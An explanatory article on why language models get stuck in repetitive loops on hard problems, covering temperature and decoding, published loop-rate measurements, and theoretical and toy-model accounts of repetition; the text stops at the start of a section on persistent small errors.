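# Why language models repeat themselves on problems beyond their ability, and whether this keeps them from finding new solutions

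## What does it mean for a language model to be stuck in a loop?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it is given. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated problem-solvers all work this way. Language models often repeat themselves on problems near or beyond the limit of their ability. A model may print the same sentence until it reaches its length limit, derive the same small fact over and over, resend a command that just failed, or reach the same wrong answer in attempt after attempt. People loosely call all of this "being stuck in a loop".

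A looping model uses up computing time and returns nothing. It also seems unlikely to find a solution that nobody has shown it, because it keeps going back to the same step. Whether this is right depends on what exactly repeats and what counts as a new solution, and neither is clear from the everyday word "loop".

### How a model picks the next word

Language models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and they write one token at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps in this cycle. The model starts from its context, which is all the text it can currently see: the instructions, the question, and whatever it has written so far. From the context it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution.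 A separate procedure, the decoder, chooses one token from that distribution and adds it to the end of the context. The model then repeats the calculation with the longer context.

That feedback makes loops possible. Each sentence the model writes stays in the context with the user's question and can influence every later token, even if the sentence is a mistake or a repeat.

The formula that turns scores into probabilities is the softmax. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write it as

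pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the score of option i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all the options. T is the temperature, a number that the user or developer can often set. A high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it.

Suppose a model in the middle of a proof has three ways to continue, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities. At temperature 0.2, dividing the scores by 0.2 gives 10, 5 and 0, whose exponentials are about 22,026, 148 and 1.

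| Option | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 66.5% | 99.3% |
| B | 1 | 24.5% | 0.67% |
| C | 0 | 9.0% | 0.005% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the odds of A against B from under 3 to 1 to about 148 to 1. If the model returns ten times to a point where the same three options have the same scores, it would choose A all ten times in about 1.7% of runs at temperature 1 and about 93% at temperature 0.2. If A is "restate the last fact", the lower temperature turns a mild preference for restating it into near-certain repetition.

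Temperature 0 is a special case, because the formula would divide by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software usually treats this setting as an instruction to take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Under fixed numerical conditions, the same context then always yields the same next token. Google strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 in its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* and warns that lower settings may lead to looping.

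Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how spread out a distribution is. With natural logarithms, the distribution in the example has an entropy of 0.83 at temperature 1 and 0.04 at temperature 0.2. Three equally likely options have an entropy of 1.10, and a distribution with all its probability on one option has zero. In ordinary model output, most tokens are near the bottom of this range. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy of more than a million tokens that the open model Qwen3-8B wrote while working on contest mathematics. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had more than 0.672. The low-entropy tokens were word endings and pieces of formulas, while the high-entropy ones were words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose". Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forks because the reasoning can branch there. However,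 according to *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), it remains unclear whether a high-entropy token marks a real branching point or only uncertainty.

### Models that reason in writing

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when its prompt included a sample problem with only the answer. When the sample also included worked steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The written steps go into the context, so later tokens can build on them.

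A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one way to produce such a model. For each question, the training program drew 16 answers from the model, rewarded those with a correct final result in the required format, and adjusted the model to make better-than-average answers more probable. The reward did not prescribe how to reason. During training, accuracy on a 2024 high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew much longer, and the model began to re-check its work, reflect and change methods. Its use of the word "wait" also rose suddenly. Because these models succeed partly by going back over earlier work, it is harder to tell useful re-checking from the start of a loop.

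Distillation means training a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In the version that Hinton and colleagues introduced, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for all the options, including the wrong ones. DeepSeek's students learned from text instead, and according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the Qwen-based ones, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on roughly 800,000 samples that DeepSeek had curated with R1. These students are free to download and cheap to run, and researchers have used them for many of the published measurements of looping.

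### Five kinds of repetition

Researchers have studied at least five behaviours under the heading of repetition. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | Example | Can the model see the earlier copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim loop | "So x must be even. So x must be even. So x must be even…" until the output limit | Yes |
| Semantic loop | "So x must be even. In other words, 2 divides x. This tells us that x is not odd…" | Yes |
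| Failed action tried again | The model asks to open *report.txt*, gets the reply "file not found", and asks to open *report.txt* | Yes |
| Wrong answer kept after correction | A user writes that 42 is wrong; the model goes over its algebra and answers 42 | Yes |
| Independent attempts with the same wrong answer | Ten separate runs start from the bare question, and eight of them end in 42 | No |

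Verbatim loops are the easiest to detect, because a program can count repeated strings. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens occurs in it at least 20 times. This threshold is a convention, and meeting it doesn't show whether the model was making progress before the repetition began. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes looping more broadly, as a process in which the model begins to repeat spans of text already in the context and its own output then reinforces the repetition.

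Such counts can miss a semantic loop, because it need not repeat any long string. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic loops in the model's internal activity. They sorted the sentences of a looping response into 200 groups by the similarity of their internal representations. In the case they plotted, from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from a DeepSeek model, the output began cycling through the same few groups before it started repeating word for word.

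Pipis and colleagues also show a semantic loop turning into word-for-word repetition, in a contest problem about pairing the letters A to L into six two-letter words. A 1.5-billion-parameter student model counted the possible pairings correctly, derived several times that each word is a pair of letters in alphabetical order, and then repeated one statement of that fact endlessly. On another problem, about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, the same model made an error, reached a contradiction, started over, and made the same error again, several times. This is also a semantic loop, although each attempt looks like a new start.

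Repetition is sometimes useful. A programmer who changes a line of code has good reason to run the same test again. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a paper on measuring how AI agents work through problems, counts repeated reasoning, queries or actions only when they bring no new evidence, no meaningful change in the input and no progress. This definition is closer to the ordinary sense of "stuck" than a count of repeated strings, but applying it requires judging what counts as progress.

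Failed actions come up when a model works as an agent, with software called a harness turning its output into actions such as running code or searching files. After each action, the harness records the model's output and the result, then prompts the model to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, points out that almost every harness copies the failed command into the record word for word, followed by the error message. The model's context then contains both a reason to avoid the command and a complete copy of it.

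In question-answering, the closest counterpart to a loop is a model repeating a wrong answer after it has been corrected. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) put a model's previous wrong answer into the context and asked for another attempt. On average across mathematics and programming problems and two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the model repeated that answer 62.8% of the time without feedback and 35.9% of the time with it. Only the lower figure measures repetition after correction, because a model without feedback may repeat its answer when nothing in the context indicates that it is wrong.

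Independent attempts differ from all of these because no attempt has an earlier one in its context. Any agreement between them must therefore come from the problem and the model's probabilities, not from copying. In the same experiments by Chen and colleagues, 47% of the wrong answers to mathematics problems matched an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. For short programming tasks, 77% to 78% of failed programs gave exactly the same failing test output as an earlier one. These shares tend to rise with the number of attempts, because each new attempt has more earlier ones to match. Two quite different programs can also fail a test in the same way. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses a stricter notion, "stubborn errors", for cases where most of the sampled attempts agree on a single wrong answer, and treats them as signs of a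 misconception rather than a slip.

### Three senses of a new attempt

A model that stops repeating itself does something new, but "new", like "loop", can mean several things. An attempt is new within the run if it differs from everything the model has already tried in the current context. It is new relative to the model's usual output if the model rarely produces it, even when asked the same question many times. It is new to human knowledge if nobody has come up with it before.

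The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, drew a similar distinction for people. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden calls this psychological creativity because the idea is new to the girl, though Shakespeare had it first. Historical creativity requires that, so far as we know, no one has had the idea before. It is hard to establish what would be new to a language model, because its training data includes so much human writing. Researchers can measure how rare a correct solution is in the model's output by sampling many attempts at a problem and checking whether any is correct, a measure known as pass@k. Boden also requires a creative idea to be surprising and valuable. A random string of tokens may well be new to the model, new in history and rare in the model's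 output, but it is worthless, so the search for new solutions also needs some way to recognise a good one.

Evidence about one sense of "new" may not settle another. In the worked example, greedy decoding takes option A at every visit, so the run contains nothing new. Yet option C has a probability of 9% at temperature 1, and the softmax never gives any option a probability of exactly zero. A loop under greedy decoding therefore shows that the model's most probable step makes no progress, but the model may still have alternatives that would. Sampling may rarely find a solution that depends on them, however. If a solution needed option C at five separate points, with the same probabilities each time, only about one run in 170,000 would find it at temperature 1.

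An idea can also be new to the world without being rare in the model's output. A standard technique, applied to a question that no mathematician had worked on, might appear in most of a model's runs and still give a new result. Conversely, a proof that a model reaches once in ten thousand attempts might already be in a textbook.

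## How often do models loop, and do harder problems cause it?

Most published loop rates come from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, because anyone can download them and choose their decoding settings. Far fewer studies cover the leading commercial models, and those that do mostly use the vendor's default settings. Rates from small open models are therefore a poor guide to how often a leading model loops in ordinary use.

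### Loop rates on contest mathematics

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. They generated 20 responses of up to 30,000 tokens to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They did not use a repetition penalty because they wanted to study the effect of temperature. This penalty is an optional decoder setting that lowers the scores of tokens already in the text.

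All nine models looped under greedy decoding. A response counted as looping if the same 30-token string occurred in it at least 20 times. The DeepSeek students built on Qwen looped in 76% of responses at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. In the OpenThinker3 family, the students had learned from the outputs of the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B. The 1.5-billion-parameter student looped in 30% of responses, the 7-billion-parameter student in 10% and the teacher in 4%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in what the students learned. Looping fell as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings.

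The greedy looping rates rest on less evidence than 1,200 independent responses per model would provide, because the 20 responses to each problem differ only through small variations in the computer's arithmetic. When Pipis and colleagues had QwQ-32B continue one text greedily five times, they got only two different continuations. The effective sample is therefore closer to 60 problems than to 1,200 responses. That is enough to distinguish a looping rate of 76% from one of 37%, but not to rank two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model that looped 43% and 45% of the time.

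The measured rate also depends on how many repeats count as a loop. Raising the minimum from 20 to 60 lowers the rate for the 1.5-billion Qwen student only from 76% to 72%, but lowers the rate for the 32-billion one from 37% to 22%. Some of the larger model's loops must therefore have long repeating units, start late or end on their own. A looser rule, which counts any response where a 10-token string occurs ten times, would raise QwQ-32B's rate from 4% to 49%. Pipis and colleagues read the extra responses this rule flagged and found that nearly all were not loops, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression. Under every rule they tried, the smaller models in each of these two families looped more.

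The same pattern held on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Smaller models looped more than larger ones, and the OpenThinker3 students looped much more than their teacher.

### Tasks designed to cause loops

Duan and colleagues looked for tasks that make models loop and built a benchmark, LoopBench, from them. (*LoopGuard* (2026) has a different benchmark of the same name.) Duan's LoopBench has 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks, all written by OpenAI's GPT-5. Three tasks are long calculations: square roots, long division, and Newton's method for finding roots to hundreds of digits. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, circles of truth-tellers and liars, paths through grids with obstacles, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. A standing instruction requires the model to write out every step.

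Duan and colleagues count two kinds of verbatim loop. A numerical loop is a block of digits whose consecutive repeats add up to more than 500 tokens. A statement loop is a sentence or group of sentences that appears more than a set number of times. They tested the open models at temperatures of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.0, always with a mild repetition penalty, and the commercial models at their default settings.

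At temperature 0.6, the 7-billion Qwen student looped on 62% of LoopBench. It looped on only two of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, and on 7.5% of 200 graduate-level questions from a broader test, SuperGPQA. The commercial models looped less often on LoopBench. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% of it with thinking on and 6.7% with thinking off, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3% and 7.4%. Others looped much more often, up to 23.4% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash with thinking on. Most of the commercial models' loops were numerical. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's reasoning model looped on one problem, and no other commercial model looped. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

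Six of the open models appear in both studies, so their rates can be set side by side.

| Model | AIME 2024–25, greedy (Pipis and colleagues) | AIME 2025, temperature 0.1 (Duan and colleagues) | LoopBench, temperature 0.1 (Duan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek student, Qwen 7B | 49% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek student, Qwen 32B | 37% | 10% | 67% |
| DeepSeek student, Llama 8B | 54% | 17% | 70% |
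| QwQ-32B | 4% | 0% | 46% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 10% | 53% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 17% | 48% |

The rates in the two AIME columns differ by a factor of roughly three to five for the models that loop in both. The study with the lower rates used a temperature slightly above zero, a repetition penalty, a different rule for counting loops, and problems from only one year. The penalty may account for much of the gap, since it acts directly against repeated text, but neither study isolates its effect. A rate such as "49% of responses" therefore depends on the decoder settings as well as the model.

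### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues conclude that larger models loop less. Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and either a model's size or whether it was distilled. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because they rest on different comparisons.

Pipis and colleagues compare models of different sizes within a family, where the training is similar, while Duan and colleagues compare 20 open models from many families, where differences in training can easily outweigh size. Duan and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter student of a later version of DeepSeek-R1, which looped on 15% of LoopBench at temperature 0.6, while the 32-billion-parameter student of the original R1 looped on 50%. Among the Qwen-based students of the original R1, however, the total looping rate falls as size increases at every temperature. For the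 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the rates are 92%, 76% and 67% at temperature 0.1, and 19%, 15% and 14% at temperature 1.0.

The Qwen3 family shows another reason for the disagreement. These are its LoopBench rates at temperature 0.6:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |

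In LoopBench, statement loops fall by more than half as the models grow, but numerical loops become more common, so the total hardly changes. AIME solutions seldom need hundreds of digits, and the loops that Pipis and colleagues describe on those problems consist of repeated sentences. The two studies therefore broadly agree that larger models within a family produce fewer sentence loops. They differ on long strings of digits, which only LoopBench requires. Larger models may produce more numerical loops because they are more likely to continue a 500-digit calculation where a smaller model stops early, but nobody seems to have tested this.

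Some of the numerical loops may be correct answers. One published example is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. A model that writes one digit per token would exceed the 500-token threshold by answering correctly. Duan and colleagues chose that threshold believing that no problem needed more than 500 digits.

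### Long tasks and hard tasks

Much of LoopBench seems to measure how a model handles long, regular output. Extracting a square root digit by digit is tedious but takes no insight. The published Tower of Hanoi example has 20 disks, and its shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The answer can clearly describe the pattern instead of listing every move, although the standing instruction forbids skipping steps. AIME problems are short and often require insight, and the same models loop on them much less. Duan and colleagues similarly trace numerical loops to calculations that require long expansions with repeating digits.

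Statement loops are closer to the everyday sense of being stuck. Duan and colleagues found that they often begin after the model has written that it cannot solve the problem but will try again. Yet at least two of the published puzzles have no solution. In the path-planning example, a route must go from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9) in steps that change one coordinate by 1. Apart from the start and the goal, it must avoid every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. Each step changes the sum by 1, so any route has to pass through a point with sum 3, and all of those are blocked. In the logicians' example, each logician knows that every row adds up to 50 and can see the other numbers in the row. Each could work out the hidden number at once by subtraction, but in the puzzle all of them remain ignorant for 35 rounds.

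A model that loops on such a puzzle has failed to notice that the puzzle is impossible, which is a different weakness from failing to find a solution that exists. Two examples are too few to estimate how many of the 700 problems have this defect.

### Is difficulty the cause?

The most direct evidence on difficulty comes from the AIME experiments. Pipis and colleagues ranked the 15 problems in each of the four exams by how often the model solved them at temperature 0.8. They then measured how often it looped under greedy decoding on the five easiest and five hardest problems from each exam. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 13% of responses to the easy problems and 51% to the hard ones. Even if each problem counts as a single observation, that gap is nearly three times its standard error. All the other model families except Phi-4 showed the same pattern.

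Using two temperatures was sensible because a response that loops until it reaches the length limit usually contains no final answer and counts as wrong. Ranking problems by greedy accuracy would therefore have put those with the most loops among the "hard" ones almost automatically. Responses rarely loop at temperature 0.8, so the ranking mostly reflects other failures.

"Hard" here means only that this particular model often gets the problem wrong. The ranking does not show whether a problem needs an unusual idea, involves many cases or belongs to a topic that the training data covered badly, and each of these might encourage looping in a different way. Hard problems also tend to need longer responses, which leave more room for a loop to start. Suppose a model had a 2% chance of falling into a permanent loop in every thousand tokens, regardless of the problem. It would loop in about 10%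 of responses that needed 5,000 tokens and 45% of those that needed 30,000. Length alone could then produce a gap almost as wide as the one between the easy and hard problems. Pipis and colleagues varied difficulty directly in synthetic graph puzzles and found that making the puzzles easier nearly eliminated looping, but the easier puzzles also had shorter paths.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares a model's output on the same 20 problems with thinking on and off. Loops appeared in the model's long reasoning traces when thinking was on. With thinking off, it never looped at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, although it solved only 42% to 48% of the problems, so difficulty alone was not enough to cause looping. Switching off thinking changes both the style and the length of the text, and the comparison does not show which change matters.

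Pipis and colleagues also found that some ordinary chat models in the Qwen and Phi-4 families barely looped on AIME, even under a looser threshold of ten repeats, while reasoning models built from the same families looped heavily. They suspect the reasoning models' training data is partly responsible, because it contains so much restating and backtracking.

The Phi-4 exception shows that a model can loop on a problem it has already solved. Both Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. In the responses Pipis and colleagues read, the model would often reach the answer, start to present it, and then repeat a remark about producing the answer in plain text until it ran out of tokens. Their preliminary explanation is that the model looped more on easy problems because it reached this stage more often.

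Most of the small open models tested were more likely to loop under greedy decoding on problems they usually failed. It is still unclear whether difficulty raises the risk of looping at each point in a response or mainly makes the response longer.

### What is known about frontier models

No one appears to have published a rate of verbatim looping on mathematics for the leading models of 2026, and the available evidence is indirect. Google warns that low temperatures can cause trouble in Gemini 3, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning, but gives no figures. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, one user reports endless reasoning loops in 3% to 5% of requests for a single workload that sent more than 100 prompts at once. It is also becoming harder for outsiders to repeat the greedy-decoding experiments. According to the blog post *Gemini 3.6 Flash and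 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature...*, Google tells developers in its migration guide that these two models ignore any temperature setting.

Researchers who study agents count repeated actions instead of repeated text. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) flags a repetitive action when an agent calls the same tool with identical arguments in at least three consecutive turns. It flags stagnant reasoning when the wording of two consecutive reasoning steps is more than 75% similar. One anonymised model repeated actions in 28.9% of its runs and showed stagnant reasoning in 55.3%, compared with 12.4% and 3.6% for another. The first model looks about twice as prone to looping when measured by repeated actions, and 15 times as prone when measured by stagnant reasoning.

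The clearest figures for named frontier models come from *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026), in which models had to get from one Wikipedia page to another by choosing links. At each step the model saw the current page's title, the target, the pages visited so far and up to 50 links, and it had a limit of 30 steps. A game counted as a loop if the model visited any page more than once. Gemini 3 looped in 13% of easy games, where the shortest route was three or four links, and in 86% of hard games, where it was seven or eight. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of the hard games.

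Difficulty here depends on the map of links and not on the model's own success rate, which removes one weakness of the AIME comparison. But game length still complicates the results. When Gemini 3 won an easy game, it averaged less than one step more than the shortest route, so the game ended after four or five moves. A lost game always runs to 30 moves, which leaves many more chances to return to an earlier page. Revisits may therefore be a result of losing as well as a cause.

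Revisiting a page can also be sensible, since returning to a well-connected page is one way out of a dead end. When Gemini 3 revisited a page, it still won 62% of easy games but only 10% of hard ones. Comparing revisits within the first few moves of easy and hard games would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of game length, but the published rates cover whole games.

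## Why does difficulty make a model repeat itself?

Small open models loop more on the problems they usually fail. Researchers have proposed two explanations for why a model that cannot find the next step repeats an old one instead of writing a wrong step or stopping. One is that models fall back on repetition when their knowledge runs out. The other is that imperfect training can leave an easy, repetitive step more probable than any single new one.

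### Repetition when knowledge runs out

The fallback explanation comes from experiments on models now several generations old. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) compiled 95 list questions with at most 15 correct answers each and prompted models for 25. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". The rings have five colours, so a model that keeps to the format has to fill the other 20 lines with something else. Ivgi and colleagues labelled each line as correct, invented, or a repeat of an earlier line. They tested four open model families (Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3), mostly with greedy decoding.

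The Pythia models give the cleanest comparison of model sizes because they share the same training data. The larger ones gave more correct answers, repeated themselves less and made up more answers. Longer training had a similar effect. After its first 2 to 4 billion training tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly repeated itself, while later versions repeated less and made up more. Training models to follow instructions generally had the same effect, although the largest Llama 3 model more often stopped early or changed the subject.

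In another test, Ivgi and colleagues replaced the real subjects of 100 list questions with made-up names, such as a manga artist called Haru Tanemura, so the questions had no correct answers. Invented answers accounted for about 15% of the output of Pythia models with under a billion parameters and over 30% for larger ones, while repeats were a smaller share of the larger models' output. None of the Pythia models declined to answer.

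Ivgi and colleagues use the term "degenerate text" for output that follows a pattern without copying exactly, such as a list of web addresses that differ by one letter, or the same facts about an actress in slightly different words. In their ordering, models move from repetition to degenerate text to invented facts as they grow stronger. The list experiments have no label for degenerate text, so they directly support only the move from repetition to invention. The evidence for the middle stage comes from biographies, where Ivgi and colleagues divided the number of different tokens by the total number. Wikipedia biographies typically score 0.7 to 0.8. The weaker models' biographies dropped below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, and the stronger models' scores declined more slowly.

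Within a single long output, the order is reversed. A model usually listed correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats, and this held for every combination of model and dataset in the study. Part of this pattern comes from the task itself, because the first item in a list cannot repeat anything and each later item has more earlier ones it could repeat. Ivgi and colleagues compared the observed order with a random one, and that comparison doesn't account for this effect.

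Raising the temperature reduced repetition, but in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, which still lacked the facts it needed, invented answers replaced the repeats and the number of correct answers fell.

These experiments are better evidence of when models repeat themselves than of why. Ivgi and colleagues created uncertainty through their choice of questions and did not measure it in the models' probabilities. The tasks also required recall rather than reasoning. Greedy decoding chooses a repeated line only when it is more probable than any new line, and calling repetition the simplest fallback does not explain why it would be.

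### How a hard step loses to an easy one

Pipis and colleagues propose that models repeat themselves because restating a known fact is easier to learn than taking the next logical step. Suppose a student model learns from a teacher's written proofs. At a certain point the teacher usually writes the next step, but sometimes restates a known fact. The student can learn to restate by copying from the context. The next step depends on details of the problem that the student may not pick up. If it misses them, it can't distinguish between situations that call for different steps.

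Their Proposition 3.1 describes an extreme case. There are n kinds of situation, all equally common in the training data. In every situation, the teacher takes the same easy action a₀ with probability p. Otherwise, it takes a hard action aᵢ that is unique to situation i. The student cannot tell the situations apart, so it has to use one set of probabilities for all of them. The best-fitting student gives the easy action probability p and each hard action probability (1 − p)/n.

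To see why, let q₀ be the student's probability for the easy action and qᵢ its probability for hard action i. Training minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's choice:

L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ

The probabilities must add up to 1, so the student can raise one only by lowering another. At the minimum, no such exchange reduces L. A small increase in any of the probabilities must therefore reduce L at the same rate, which we can call μ:

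p/q₀ = μ and (1 − p)/(n qᵢ) = μ

Rearranging gives q₀ = p/μ and qᵢ = (1 − p)/(nμ). Adding q₀ and the probabilities of the n hard actions gives 1/μ, which must equal 1, so μ = 1. The student therefore assigns each action a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training data.

With p = 0.3, the teacher prefers the hard step by 0.7 to 0.3. The student's preference depends on how many hard steps it confuses:

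| Hard steps the student cannot tell apart | Probability of each hard step | Probability of the easy step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

Greedy decoding picks the easy step when n is 3 or more. In general, it does so when n exceeds (1 − p)/p. Even if the teacher restates only 10% of the time, the student can therefore give restating the highest probability if it confuses ten or more steps.

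In this example, the student gives restating the fact a probability of 0.3, the same as the teacher does, and divides the other 0.7 among new steps. Greedy decoding picks the single most likely option, which is restating, because no individual new step is as likely. After restating the fact, the student faces the same decision with the same probabilities, so it restates the fact again. Sampling at temperature 1 would break the loop quickly, but with n = 5 the student would choose the right step only 14% of the time at each decision.

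Pipis and colleagues apply the proposition to whole steps, but a step in a proof is a string of tokens, and greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If all five candidate steps began with the same word, that word would have a probability of 0.7, and greedy decoding would choose it over the restatement. Whether the proposition predicts a loop in a given text therefore also depends on how early the candidate steps diverge.

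### A test on star-shaped graphs

The student in the proposition ignores its context, but Transformers, the neural networks behind most large language models, can use everything they have written so far. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained small Transformers on a path-finding task adapted from Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024).

The original task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms of equal length leading out from a central node, the root. The model receives the connections in random order and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the root to the goal. The only difficult decision is which arm to enter. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) explains why models fail to learn it. During training, the model sees the correct path so far whenever it predicts the next node. Once the path has entered an arm, the model can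 find that node by looking up a single connection. This shortcut works for nearly every prediction, so only predicting the arm's first node can teach the model to work backwards from the goal. Models trained in the standard way therefore choose an arm at random.

Pipis and colleagues put a start node before the root and replaced the direct paths with training walks that, at each node, move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back corresponds to restating a known fact, and choosing the arm corresponds to finding the next step of a proof. Under the proposition, a student at the root should give each of five arms probability 0.14 and the jump back 0.3. A perfect student would walk straight to the goal under greedy decoding.

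They trained a model with 85 million parameters on 2 million of these walks. Under greedy decoding, the model reached the goal in only 5.48% of new graphs, although picking an arm at random would succeed in 20%. It moved back and forth between the start and the root. At temperature 0.2, it jumped back from the root an average of 6.16 times per walk, then reached the goal 19.83% of the time. This is almost exactly chance, so the added randomness got the model into an arm but did not help it choose the right one.

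In that version, the training walks never entered a wrong arm, so the model had no examples of trying one and coming back. Pipis and colleagues then added exploration to the walks. At the root, a walk took the correct arm with probability 0.5, one of the wrong arms with probability 0.2, and the jump back with probability 0.3. After this training, accuracy rose with temperature, because the model could now try one arm after another. But even at temperature 1, its walks were 2.74 times as long as a perfect student's. That figure comes from a corrected version of the paper, published in October 2026. An earlier version gave a ratio of more than four. Both figures support the conclusion that sampling makes up for poor choices of arm by allowing more tries, without improving the choices.

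Shorter arms made the correct choice learnable. On these easier graphs, the 85-million-parameter model had almost perfect accuracy and no loops under greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues then trained smaller models on the same graphs:

| Model | Jumps from root to start per walk, greedy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, 85 million parameters | 0 | Nearly 100% at all temperatures |
| 2 layers, 14.2 million parameters | 10.35 | 28% to 35%, depending on temperature |
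| 1 layer, 7.1 million parameters | 52.96 | 6% under greedy decoding, 15% at temperature 1 |

In the graphs with long arms, the step was hard because of how the model was trained. Here the model looped again, but the step was hard because the model was too small. This supports the idea that several kinds of difficulty can lead to looping, and fits the finding that smaller models in the same family tend to loop more.

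The smaller models also did not match the proposition. The jump back had a frequency of 0.3 in the training data. When each walk counts equally, its average probability was 0.29 in the 12-layer model, 0.36 in the two-layer model and 0.53 in the one-layer model. After 1% of the training steps on the long-armed graphs, large models did something similar, with averages of 0.37 without exploration and 0.43 with it. Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks learn common, simple patterns first and overrate them until they learn the harder ones. If so, real students may loop even when the proposition implies they should not.

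### The letter-pairing loop

The loop on Problem I-7 of the 2025 AIME resembles the hard-step mechanism. Letters are paired into six two-letter words, which are sorted alphabetically, and the task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. To make progress, a solver has to notice something about the structure, such as that if the last word contains G, no word can consist of two letters from H to L, because it would come after the word with G. The student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, only restated how the words are formed.

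Pipis and colleagues tested whether progress was still possible from there by cutting the text off where the final loop began and generating new continuations. All five greedy continuations from the student looped. The five from its teacher, QwQ-32B, included only two distinct texts. Neither looped, and one reached the correct answer. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at each of two temperatures and asked GPT-5 whether each continuation contained at least one useful observation from a list. At temperature 0.7, GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations did, compared with 1 of the student's. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 and 8.

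The student could therefore produce a useful step, but rarely, and greedy decoding never chose one. This is consistent with the proposition but also with other explanations, because the counts show only that useful steps had low probability, not how the remaining probability was distributed. A student that confused many plausible next steps could give the same result as one that had learned to restate too much.

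The proposition also requires training data that contains easy, repetitive steps, and reasoning traces contain more of these than chat answers do. Duan and colleagues' results on LoopBench, their set of loop-prone tasks, are consistent with this difference. At temperature 0.6, Qwen2.5 chat models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters repeated sentences in 0.8%, 0% and 0.6% of responses. DeepSeek's Qwen students of the same sizes did so in 45%, 37% and 36%. Both groups repeated digits at similar rates, between 14% and 25%. So the chat models did loop, but they mainly avoided loops that restate an argument. The two groups differ in more than the amount of restating in their training data, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

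### Small errors that persist

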